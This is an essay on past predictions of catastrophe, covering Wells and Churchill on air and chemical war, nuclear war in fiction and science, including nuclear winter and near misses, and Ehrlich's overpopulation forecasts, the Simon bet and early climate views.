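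Wells (1921) argued in *Preface to the 1921 Edition* that aircraft change war from an affair of "fronts" into one of "areas", because they can pass over an army and attack the country behind it. Each side can therefore do terrible damage to the other, but bombing alone is unlikely to decide the war. He remained sure of this thesis and thought events had strengthened it. When the novel was reissued during the Second World War, Wells (1941) proposed his own epitaph: "I told you so. You damned fools."

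He had some right to say so. The First World War was long and indecisive, aircraft bombed London and Paris, and the winners suffered almost as badly as the losers. But trenches, machine guns and artillery caused the stalemate, and aircraft played a fairly small part. A preface to a 1917 reprint conceded that the book was weak on anti-aircraft guns and "still more negligent of submarines". Wells also greatly underestimated governments. They borrowed, printed money and rationed food, and most of them kept their armies supplied for years. Russia came closest to what he predicted, and after a visit there he wrote that his chapter on the collapse of civilization no longer seemed so funny. But the collapse there produced a new and very strong government instead of lasting anarchy.

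The same pre-war books can be counted as failed or successful predictions, depending on how precisely one states their warnings. The German invasion of England that Chesney and Le Queux described never happened, but Britain did fight a terrible war against Germany, as many authors after 1900 had said it would.

### The fear of extinction in the 1920s

In September 1924 Winston Churchill, then out of Parliament, published *Shall we all commit suicide?* (Churchill, 1924) in Nash's Pall Mall Magazine. The essay warned that people might now be able to exterminate themselves. Churchill's biographer Martin Gilbert thought it made "the greatest impact" of anything he wrote in this period (quoted in Freeman, 2010, *Churchill Asks the Perennial Question*). Churchill reprinted the essay in *Thoughts and Adventures* (Churchill, 1932), where he insisted that he had written it "in deadly earnest".

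Churchill began by claiming that people had always been violent but had lacked the means to do much harm. In the Stone Age a man with a club could not catch many others. Later rulers had armies but struggled to feed them. Twentieth-century states overcame these limits because they could borrow enormous sums, move millions of men by rail and rely on the loyalty of whole populations, and scientists then gave them new weapons.

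He added that the war had stopped just before it became much worse. For 1919 the Allies had planned to send thousands of airplanes against German cities and to carry a quarter of a million men forward across country in vehicles. They also had new poison gases that only a secret mask could protect against. War offices kept the research after the armistice, so the next war would start with improved versions of these weapons. Churchill imagined a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a town, pilotless aircraft guided by radio, and laboratories preparing anthrax for horses and cattle and plague for people. He expected Germany to want revenge. He thought the League of Nations was the only path to safety, but that it was far too weak as it stood.

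The essay is less consistent about extinction than its title suggests. Churchill wrote that mankind had "the tools by which it can unfailingly accomplish its own extermination", but a few pages later he expected an evenly matched war to ruin the world and greatly reduce its population, which would still leave survivors. None of the weapons that armies had in 1924 could have killed everyone, and the more powerful ones he listed were guesses. He also worried that a "base, degenerate, immoral race" might use some new invention to enslave a better one, a fear that resembles prewar stories of racial invasion.

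*The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024), a New York Times essay, collects similar warnings from people with very different politics. The philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, a eugenicist, wrote in 1924 that "our best prophets" feared people would use their growing knowledge "to commit suicide". Wells, a socialist, thought that failing to learn from the war would lead to either extinction or extreme degradation. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, also a socialist, wrote in 1925 that if people could use the forces inside the atom, only divine intervention would save humanity from annihilation. His warning depended on a discovery nobody had yet made, whereas Churchill claimed that the means of extermination already existed.

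Some fears of the decade concerned machines more than war. The detective novelist R. Austin Freeman argued in 1921 that dependence on technology was degrading the human species and might destroy it, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) artificial workers wipe out humanity. Harper writes that such fears gripped the public in the 1920s, but he cites mostly famous authors, who are better evidence of what prominent people believed than of what the wider public believed.

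Novelists in the same years usually imagined the ruin of civilization rather than human extinction. In Edward Shanks's *The People of the Ruins* (1920), a physics teacher falls into suspended animation during a workers' uprising in 1924 and wakes 150 years later in an England that has forgotten how to build machines. In Cicely Hamilton's *Theodore Savage* (1922), each side in a new war deliberately drives the other's city dwellers into the countryside, where they starve and fight over food. The hero, once a comfortable civil servant, ends up in a tribe that is terrified of science. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction groups both novels with P. Anderson Graham's *The Collapse of Homo Sapiens* (1923) and others as bitter parables about people who deserve to lose civilization because they cannot stop fighting. This description fits Hamilton's novel better than Shanks's, in which the disaster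 begins with a revolution at home. Unlike Chesney, neither novelist proposed a larger army as the solution.

### What became of the fears

Much of what Churchill feared happened. Fifteen years after his essay, Germany began another war, which killed tens of millions of people, most of them civilians. The Japanese army spread plague in Chinese cities. In 1944 Germany launched pilotless flying bombs at London, and in 1945 the United States used two atomic bombs. These were much larger than the orange-sized bomb he had imagined, but far more powerful than anything he had described. The League of Nations failed to prevent any of this. But the war did not come close to wiping out humanity, and industrial society recovered within a few years in most of the countries that had fought.

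Poison gas is the best example of a danger that people averted. Less than a year after Churchill's essay, governments signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Harper notes that armies did not use chemical weapons on European battlefields in the Second World War, and he takes this as a sign that people can act on such warnings. But the treaty cannot be the whole reason, because it did not stop countries from making or storing gas, and Italy, which had ratified it, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 against an army that had none. Britain and Germany both had large stocks, and each expected the other to retaliate. Germany murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its death camps, where the victims could not retaliate. Fear of reprisal therefore probably did at least as much as the law to keep gas off European battlefields.

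The fear of bombing was partly exaggerated, at least in Britain. In 1937 British planners estimated that a German air offensive would last sixty days and kill about 600,000 people. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war. The planners had multiplied the casualties per ton of bombs in a few First World War raids by the tonnage they expected Germany to drop, and both numbers were too high. The general fear of bombing was more accurate than this estimate, since Allied raids killed several hundred thousand civilians in Germany. Germany still kept fighting until armies occupied it, which roughly fits Wells's argument that air war would be indecisive.

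The historian Niall Ferguson argues in *Science fiction’s curious ability to predict the future* that the exaggeration also affected policy, because Britain's appeasement of Germany in the 1930s rested partly on an inflated fear of what the Luftwaffe, the German air force, could do to London. He compares the destruction people imagined to that caused by Wells's Martians. Churchill had hoped that fear of the next war would lead governments to strengthen the League. If Ferguson is right, it instead helped persuade Britain to make concessions to Hitler, who went to war anyway.

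## Nuclear war in fiction and in fact

H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel thirty-one years before anyone built one, and the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction had read the novel. Once the weapon existed, in 1945, writers turned to how a nuclear war might start and whether anyone would survive it. Scientists studied the same questions, and in 1983 some warned that smoke from burning cities could kill more people than the bombs.

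### Wells's atomic bombs

In *The World Set Free*, Wells (1914) dates the discovery of atomic energy to 1933, when a chemist named Holsten makes a speck of bismuth disintegrate. Afterwards he walks around London, frightened, feeling like someone who has given a box of loaded revolvers to a nursery. He wonders whether a secret society of wise men should keep the discovery until the world is ready for it. Engineers need another twenty years to make atomic energy useful, and in 1956 France and Britain go to war with the Central European powers.

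The bombs in this war are black spheres two feet across. An airman bites off a stud to let in the air, then heaves the bomb over the side by hand. It contains Carolinum, a fictional element that gives off half its energy in seventeen days, half of what remains in the next seventeen, and so on, so the bomb keeps exploding. It melts its way into the ground and becomes a small volcano that nobody can approach for weeks or years. After bombs wreck the world's major cities, the surviving rulers meet at Brissago, on Lake Maggiore, and set up a world government.

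Wells dedicated the novel to *Interpretation of Radium* (1909), a book of lectures by Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had helped Ernest Rutherford show that radioactive elements turn into other elements. An atom releases far more energy this way than by burning, but uranium takes billions of years to break up. A professor in the novel calculates that fourteen ounces of uranium hold at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal. The professor admits that nobody knows how to release it faster, but Wells supposed that someone would find a way.

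Soddy, a scientist, had imagined the catastrophe before Wells did. He wrote that a race able to control this energy could "transform a desert continent, thaw the frozen poles", and Wells gave his fictional professor nearly the same words. But Soddy added that "a single mistake" might put the whole world back under the rule of nature. He suggested that the legend of the Fall of Man could be the memory of an earlier civilization that made such a mistake.

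In *Radio Activity*, an August 1914 interview in the New Zealand Herald, Rutherford called Wells's bomb a dream of the future, because neither extreme heat nor extreme cold affected the rate of radioactive decay. He was more open to the Martians' heat ray from *The War of the Worlds*, which he thought might not be altogether impossible with enough radium.

### What Szilard took from the novel

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* in Berlin in 1932. He left Germany soon after Hitler came to power, and in September 1933 he read in a London newspaper that Rutherford had dismissed talk of industrial-scale atomic power as "moonshine". While crossing a street, Szilard thought of a way to produce it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a single neutron could split one atom, the two neutrons released would split two more, and the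 four from those would split four. About eighty doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb they take roughly a millionth of a second. Wells's bomb works differently and burns slowly, but he was right that the site would stay radioactive.

Sources disagree about how much the novel influenced Szilard. The Nuclear Museum writes that it "triggered a fascination with atomic energy" in him, but according to the American Nuclear Society's *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction*, he considered the story mere fiction and did not count it as an inspiration. Szilard's own recollections fit the Society's version better. He said the book made a very great impression on him, but "It didn't start me thinking" about whether such things could happen. He also recalled a conversation the same year with Otto Mandl, who had brought Wells's books to German readers.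 Mandl thought people could save themselves from war only through an enterprise as heroic as leaving the earth, and Szilard answered that this would require nuclear energy. By his own account, he then stopped thinking about both the conversation and the novel until he read Rutherford's remark in London.

The novel had more influence on what Szilard did with the idea. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He said he knew what publication would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells". Holsten, in the novel, had only toyed with keeping his discovery secret. Szilard's patent would not have helped anyone build a bomb, because he did not know which element would work, and beryllium, his first candidate, does not. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split. Szilard had been thinking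 about chain reactions for five years and saw at once that uranium might sustain one.

In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago, which included Szilard, started the first man-made nuclear chain reaction. Szilard shook Fermi's hand and told him the day would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind". In a recollection that the American Institute of Physics reproduces, he says he owed his sense of the danger to Wells's novel and not to any special wisdom. He also says he had helped anyway because Germany might get the bomb first.

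The novel therefore gave Szilard a picture of the consequences and a reason for secrecy, but it taught him no physics and did not stop his work. He gave this account long after the events, so it may be neater than what happened, but it is unusually direct evidence that fiction shaped how a scientist understood a danger. It supports only the weak form of the claim that such fears come from stories, because uranium would have been just as dangerous if Wells had never written about it.

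### Fallout, relapse and a doomsday machine

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat about eighty miles away, and one of the crew later died. Newspapers around the world explained fallout to their readers. Nevil Shute, a British engineer and novelist who had moved to Australia, based the plot of *On the Beach* (1957) on fallout.

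In Shute's novel, a war has already killed everyone in the northern hemisphere. It began with an Albanian attack on Naples and escalated by mistake when NATO bombed the Soviet Union for a raid that Egypt had made in Soviet-built aircraft. The wind is carrying the radioactive dust south. In Melbourne people plant gardens, race cars and learn shorthand while they wait, and the government hands out suicide pills. An American submarine crosses the Pacific to trace a radio signal from near Seattle, and its crew finds that the signal comes from a loose window frame rocking on the transmitter key. By the end everyone is dead or about to die.

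The science of the time did not support this ending. As a rule of thumb, the radiation from ordinary fallout falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so it drops to a tenth after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. The heavier particles land within a day or so, mostly downwind of the explosion. The finer dust can circle the earth, but air crosses the equator slowly, and most of the radioactivity would decay before it reached Melbourne. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the human species would survive a war of 10,000 megatons, nearly all of it in the northern hemisphere.

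Shute avoided part of this problem by having both sides in a war between Russia and China use cobalt bombs. Neutrons from the explosion turn cobalt in the bomb's casing into cobalt-60, which takes about five years to lose half its radioactivity. The idea came from Szilard, who described it on American radio in 1950 as a warning that people might soon be able to kill everyone on earth. But no country is known to have built an arsenal of such bombs, and wind and rain would spread the radioactive dust unevenly. Earth and concrete also block much of the radiation, but Shute's characters hardly try to shelter. The way the war spreads in his novel, through mistaken identity, is much more believable than how it ends.

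Walter M. Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959) begins about six centuries after a nuclear war. The survivors blamed scientists for it and murdered them, along with almost anyone who could read. Isaac Leibowitz, an engineer, founded an order of monks in the American desert to hide and copy books, and the monks reverently preserve a circuit diagram that none of them understands. Six hundred years later, a monk builds an electric lamp. After another six hundred years, two great powers destroy the world again with nuclear weapons, while a few monks escape to a colony in space. Miller had flown on the raid that destroyed the abbey of Monte Cassino in Italy in 1944.

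Miller's plot is close to Soddy's speculation about a lost civilization that had to start again. It is also the hardest of these stories to check, because nobody knows how long a society would need to recover. Europe and Japan rebuilt within decades of 1945, but they had help from countries that still had working industry. Miller clearly exaggerates in filling his future with people who have inherited deformities, since studies of tens of thousands of children conceived by survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have found no measurable increase in hereditary disease.

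Peter George, a former Royal Air Force officer, was more interested in how a war could begin. In his thriller *Red Alert* (1958), a dying American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union without permission because he believes a surprise attack will save the West. The two governments work together to stop the planes, and they avoid a war when the last bomber fails to destroy its target.

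Stanley Kubrick bought the film rights to the novel, found the subject absurd as he worked on it, and turned it into the comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). His general thinks that fluoride in drinking water is a communist plot. One bomber gets through and sets off a Soviet Doomsday Machine, a set of cobalt bombs that explode automatically if anyone attacks the country and that nobody can switch off. The Soviets built it to deter an attack, but Dr. Strangelove complains that it could not do so because they had not yet told anyone about it.

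The US Air Force insisted that its safeguards would prevent an unauthorized attack like the one in *Dr. Strangelove*, and the film opens with a notice to that effect. Documents released decades later show that President Eisenhower had authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. The weapons on American bombers did not yet have coded locks. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built and kept secret a system called Perimeter, which could order a retaliatory launch after an attack had killed the leadership, if officers in a bunker approved. No country is known to have built the machine that ends the world in the film, but the unauthorized attack was more plausible than officials admitted.

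### Nuclear winter

All of these writers concentrated on blast and radiation. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would also start enormous fires. In December 1983, a month after the nuclear war film *The Day After* aired on American television, the journal *Science* published two papers about what the smoke would do.

Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated the effects of a 5,000-megaton war. Black soot from burning cities absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which lifts the soot higher. If it rises above the weather, rain can't wash it out, and the ground below stays dark and cold. They estimated that temperatures in the middle of the continents would fall to between −15 and −25 °C within weeks, even in summer. They thought a war of only 100 megatons might cause similar cooling if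 the bombs fell on cities. In a companion paper, Paul Ehrlich and nineteen colleagues described the failure of crops and ecosystems, and said they could not rule out human extinction.

The first model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds and no ocean to supply heat. Later models included both and found less cooling. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the large studies of the 1980s weakened the most extreme predictions but confirmed that a major war would be catastrophic for the climate. Research slowed after the Cold War and resumed in 2007, partly on smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan.

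Recent climate simulations often compare a regional war that puts 5 million tons of soot into the upper atmosphere with an American-Russian war that puts 150 million tons there. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the larger war could starve more than five billion people. Australia and New Zealand did best in their model. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses similar simulations to study damage to the ozone layer. It finds that even the regional war would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia.

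These results depend on how much soot gets that high, which scientists dispute. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a burning city and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. University scientists objected that the simulated city contained too little to burn. Real fires have given evidence for both sides. Sagan warned in 1991 that burning oil wells in Kuwait might disturb the climate across southern Asia, but their smoke stayed low and the effect was local. But smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 reached the stratosphere, and sunlight then lifted it about ten kilometers higher, as the theory predicts.

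The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, does not settle the matter. The committee did no modeling of its own and left out fallout. It proposed four war scenarios for future studies, involving 2,000 warheads, 400 warheads, 150 warheads and one warhead, and noted that many older studies had assumed far larger arsenals than now exist. It judged that countries would probably use about half of their weapons, whereas some modelers had assumed they would use them all. The committee concluded that the greatest uncertainty was in the fires and in how people would respond to the damage.

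Ross thinks the scientists' positions follow their employers' interests. If a successful first strike would starve the country that launched it, there is less reason to build weapons for one, and the weapons laboratories have tended to doubt the cooling. He notes that Edward Teller, the best-known physicist at one of those laboratories, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Sagan did want a change in nuclear policy, so he could be suspected of bias too, but neither man's motives settle how high the smoke would rise. The basic mechanism is sound, and a large war would probably cause famine far beyond the countries that fought it, but the models do not establish that it would cause extinction. A United Nations panel plans to report in 2027.

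### Two near misses

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers cornered the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and were suffering badly from heat and stale air. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down.

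The torpedo, the depth charges and the submarine's isolation are well documented, but Savitsky's order is not, and some other veterans have rejected Orlov's story. Arkhipov himself placed the most dangerous moment a little later, after the submarine had surfaced and American aircraft fired warning shots close to it. He feared that the captain would mistake this for an attack, dive and fire. The accounts agree that an exhausted crew could have started a nuclear exchange that neither government wanted. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) cites President Kennedy's guess, made without knowing about the torpedo, that the crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war.

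In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a computer almost starts a nuclear war. A few months after its release, just after midnight on September 26, Soviet satellites reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning center near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

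Petrov's story is less disputed than Arkhipov's, but people have exaggerated his power. He could report an attack but could not launch anything. Russian officials have said that the leadership would have waited for confirmation from ground radar, which detected no missiles. But commanders would have had only minutes to decide, and relations were terrible after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov's judgment removed one chance for a mistake, but nobody knows whether his superiors would have made one.

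### Eighty years without a nuclear war

Some predictions of nuclear war failed. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that if the arms race continued, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years. The arms race continued, but no country used a nuclear weapon in war. Snow's confidence was unjustified, but that does not mean the danger was small.

Eighty years without a nuclear war is consistent with a wide range of annual risks. If the chance of nuclear war had been one in a thousand every year, the world would have had a 92 percent chance of getting through those years without one. At one in a hundred, the chance would have been 45 percent. Only at something like one in twenty, where the figure falls below 2 percent, would eighty years without one be very surprising. This calculation also ignores the fact that a bad enough war would leave nobody to do it. Bunn points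 out that even an annual risk of one in a thousand adds up, and over five centuries it comes to nearly 40 percent.

Deterrence is probably a large part of the explanation. American and Soviet leaders avoided direct war for more than forty years, and both made concessions in 1962, when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. Fear of reprisal had similarly discouraged the use of poison gas on European battlefields. But deterrence works by influencing leaders' decisions, so it offers little protection against a faulty satellite or a frightened captain. It was also the reason both countries kept their forces ready to fire at short notice.

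Warnings may have helped too, though their effect is harder to show. Fear during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 quickly led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a ban on most nuclear tests. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that studies of nuclear winter had encouraged him to seek disarmament, but politicians have reasons to remember themselves as having listened to scientists. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2023) finds that nuclear winter has had very little, if any, effect on American nuclear strategy.

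Deterrence and caution thus explain why no government deliberately started a nuclear war, but luck also seems to have played a real part in getting the world through its accidents. It was reasonable to fear that a nuclear war might happen, though the fear that it would kill every human being was exaggerated, at least in Shute's version.

### The danger in 2026

The danger of nuclear war has fallen by one measure, the number of warheads, but risen by several others. According to Fox News' *World enters uncharted era as US-Russia nuclear treaty expires* (2026), the world had about 12,000 nuclear warheads in 2025, down from more than 70,000 in 1986. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia stopped inspections in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, leaving both countries without a legal limit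 for the first time in about half a century.

China has a much smaller arsenal than the United States or Russia but is expanding it. Trud's *На ръба на ядрена надпревара*, a Bulgarian newspaper article drawing on The Times, gives estimates of about 600 warheads for China, 3,700 for the United States and more than 4,300 for Russia. It also reports that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest since the clock first appeared in 1947. The clock's setting reflects the opinion of a group of experts, not a measured probability.

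Recent crises are more concrete evidence. Bunn reports that in 2022 American agencies estimated a 50 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if a Ukrainian counteroffensive threatened Crimea. In 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones, which he calls the first large-scale fighting of this kind between nuclear-armed states.

On November 19, 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It was the first such meeting between the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no talks on a new treaty. China has consistently refused to join three-way negotiations on reductions, saying its arsenal is much smaller than the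 other two countries'. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged that the declaration's goals were modest and that it was not binding.

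## Overpopulation, environmental collapse and climate

In the 1960s many biologists and novelists began to fear that people could ruin civilization without a war, by having too many children and producing too much waste. Some forecast famines that would kill hundreds of millions by the early 1980s, but those famines never came. In the same years a few scientists calculated how much the carbon dioxide from burning fuel would warm the earth, and most of their figures have held up well. Novels and films treated both dangers in much the same way, so they are little help in judging which forecast was sound.

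### Crowded New York

Harry Harrison's novel *Make Room! Make Room!* (1966) is set in New York in the last months of 1999, when the city has thirty-five million people and the world has seven billion. Andy Rusch, a police detective, shares a room with an old man named Sol, who pedals a bicycle to generate their electricity. The city rations water, and crowds riot over steaks made of soybeans and lentils. Rusch spends the book hunting a racketeer's killer. Sol blames the crowding on politicians who would not support birth control. On New Year's Eve, a screen in Times Square shows that the United States has 344 million citizens.

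The film version, *Soylent Green* (1973), moves the story to 2022 and adds a conspiracy. Its detective discovers that a company is making the public's food wafers out of human corpses. Sol complains about a year-round heat wave and the greenhouse effect, so a popular film was already combining fears of overpopulation and a hotter climate.

The world's population passed six billion in 1999, only about a billion below Harrison's figure. He overestimated the population of the United States by some sixty million and that of New York by more than a factor of four, but his worst mistake was about food.

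### Ehrlich's famines

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich (1968) began *The Population Bomb* by declaring, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." In the original edition, he then predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He later allowed slightly more time, writing that if the pessimists were right, as he thought they were, massive famines would come possibly in the early 1970s and "certainly by the early 1980's."

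Malaria control and other public health measures had cut death rates in poor countries since the 1940s, but birth rates there had stayed high. At the growth rate of the 1960s, the world's population would double in about 37 years. Ehrlich calculated that after 900 years of such growth there would be a hundred people on every square yard of the earth, sea included. The growth would therefore have to end, either because people had fewer children or because war, famine and disease killed more of them.

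That argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when growth will stop. Ehrlich based his date on recent harvests. He wrote that food production in poor countries had kept up with population until about 1958 and then fallen behind. In 1966, after two bad years, the average person had 2 percent less to eat, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Ehrlich said he had never met anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would feed itself by 1971, "if ever". He quoted one expert, Raymond Ewell, who could not see how India would feed another two hundred million people by 1980.

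Ehrlich wanted governments to limit births through incentives and penalties, and by compulsion if those failed. He also sketched three possible futures. Gizmodo's *The Population Bomb* reports that the most hopeful one included up to half a billion deaths from starvation, and that he challenged readers to come up with a more optimistic one that didn't rely on alien spaceships.

### What happened to food and families

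Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, mainly in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia. That was far fewer than Ehrlich had forecast, and too little food for too many people was not always the main cause. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years just before and after. Floods had cost farm laborers their wages while the price of rice rose sharply. In Cambodia, people starved under the Khmer Rouge.

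*The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), a hostile article from the Genetic Literacy Project, uses Our World in Data figures to show the longer trend. Large famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, and the death rate fell by about 99 percent. The comparison slightly overstates the optimists' case, because most of the 1960s deaths came from the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which Mao's policies largely caused. Much of the improvement came from ending those policies.

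Better crops account for much of the rest. Norman Borlaug, an American plant scientist working in Mexico, had bred short wheat with stiff stems. It put more of its growth into grain and stayed upright when heavily fertilized, which made older, taller varieties fall over. Other breeders did the same for rice. India's grain harvest, which one of Ehrlich's experts had expected to stay below 96 million tons for two or three years, reached about 108 million in the 1970–71 season. By 1980 India could feed itself in most years, with nearly two hundred million more people than in 1967. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t* claims that the world now needs nearly 70 percent less land to grow the same amount of crops as 55 years ago. Cereal yields alone have improved somewhat less than that, from about 1.7 tons per hectare in the late 1960s to about 4 tons now.

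Ehrlich mentioned the new wheat and rice as hopeful signs and said it was too early to judge them, so the same article's claim that he ignored this revolution in farming is unfair. But he then told readers to plan as if the pessimists were right. His defenders can't say that his warning prevented the famines, because Borlaug started work in Mexico in 1944, and India bought thousands of tons of his seed in 1966, two years before the book came out.

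Ehrlich was much closer on population itself. The world had about 3.5 billion people in 1968 and reached 7 billion in 2011, so the doubling took 43 years instead of Ehrlich's 37. But the growth rate peaked in the year he published. Women had about five children on average then and have a little over two now. Ehrlich knew that families in industrial countries had become smaller, but he did not expect the change to spread so quickly through poor countries. In *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, Moss (2026) points out that countries including China, South Korea and Japan now worry about shrinking workforces and are trying to raise their birth rates.

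Fear of overpopulation also did harm. India's government sterilized about eight million people in one year in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure or by force, and in 1980 China began to limit most couples to one child. Ehrlich had argued for compulsion, though he did not cause these policies, which had domestic supporters and reasons. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced part of the Chinese policy to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had met European researchers working on population models in the style of *The Limits to Growth*.

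### Pollution and "The Limits to Growth"

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote the report *The Limits to Growth* (1972) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, a group of businessmen, officials and scientists. They used a computer model called World3 to track how population, food, industrial output, pollution and the remaining stock of resources such as metals and fuel affected one another. In the standard run, factories produce machinery for more factories, so industry grows faster and faster. As the best mines run out, extraction takes up more of the machinery and leaves less for farms and factories. Food per person falls, and eventually population does too, well before 2100. When the team doubled the stock of resources, industry grew for longer, and pollution caused the collapse instead.

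Critics often list *The Limits to Growth* with Ehrlich's book as a failed prophecy and say it predicted that the world would run out of gold or oil by the 1990s. Those dates come from a table showing how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing and nobody found any more. *The Limits to Growth* also included a second calculation with five times the reserves, and it did not present the standard run as an exact prediction. The collapse in that run falls in the twenty-first century, so nobody can yet call it a failure. Several later researchers have found that real data roughly follow one or another of the model's scenarios, but this is weak support because most of the scenarios look alike during the decades of growth and differ mainly afterwards. Economists objected, with more reason, that the model made little allowance for rising prices, which lead people to use less of a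 scarce material, look for more of it or replace it.

John Brunner's novel *The Sheep Look Up* came out the same year. In its United States, the air is so bad that people wear masks in the street, the tap water is often unsafe, and imported worms destroy the crops. The president answers every disaster with a joke or a slogan. Austin Train, an environmentalist hiding from his own violent followers, comes back to speak and dies as a result. At the end, a woman in Ireland smells smoke and wants to call the fire brigade, but a visitor tells her the smoke is blowing over from America.

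Much of what Brunner described was already happening on a smaller scale. Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that Lake Erie had died and that Lake Michigan would soon follow. The United States then passed a strict Clean Air Act in 1970, banned most uses of the insecticide DDT in 1972 and gradually took lead out of gasoline. Its emissions of the most common air pollutants have since fallen by roughly three-quarters. It also agreed with Canada to reduce the phosphorus flowing into Lake Erie, and the fish recovered, although harmful algae have returned. The defense that warnings helped prevent the disaster fails for Ehrlich's famines, but it works fairly well for pollution. People saw and smelled the damage, writers and scientists warned that it would get worse, and new laws followed, though Brunner's novel came too late to deserve much of the credit.

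### A bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought Ehrlich was wrong about resources in general. In his view, a shortage raises the price of a material, which encourages people to find more of it or invent a substitute, so in the long run the material becomes cheaper. In 1980 he publicly offered to bet on this, and let his opponent choose the materials and any period longer than a year.

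Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal at the prices of September 29, 1980, for a total of $1,000. In 1990 they would price the same quantities again and adjust for inflation. Simon would pay the difference if the total was more than $1,000, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if the total was less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Together they were now worth about $424, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for the difference, which was $576.07 according to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb*.

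Simon won fairly, but he was lucky with the dates. Metals were expensive in 1980, after a decade of inflation and oil crises. A deep recession followed, and in 1985 the international cartel that had been propping up the price of tin collapsed. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later repeated the calculation for the ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. He would have done especially well in the 2000s, when China's growth pushed up demand for metals. One decade of prices is therefore poor evidence for either man's theory. Nor do the later results prove that metals are becoming steadily scarcer, because a few steep falls in price can cancel out many smaller rises. Metal prices are also a poor measure of famine or pollution, which were Ehrlich's main concerns.

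The two sides never agreed on a second bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon fifteen new ones, including a bet that the years 2002 to 2004 would be warmer on average than 1992 to 1994. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare rather than the state of the environment. He would have lost the temperature bet, but its terms favored Ehrlich and Schneider because a volcanic eruption in the Philippines had cooled the earth in 1992 and 1993.

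### How the climate projections did

Ehrlich had already written about the climate in *The Population Bomb*, much more cautiously than he wrote about famine. He knew that burning fuel had raised the level of carbon dioxide and strengthened the greenhouse effect, but dust and aircraft trails seemed to counteract this. He said that nobody could yet predict the result, but that a few degrees of cooling might bring an ice age, and a few degrees of warming might melt the polar ice and raise the sea by 250 feet.

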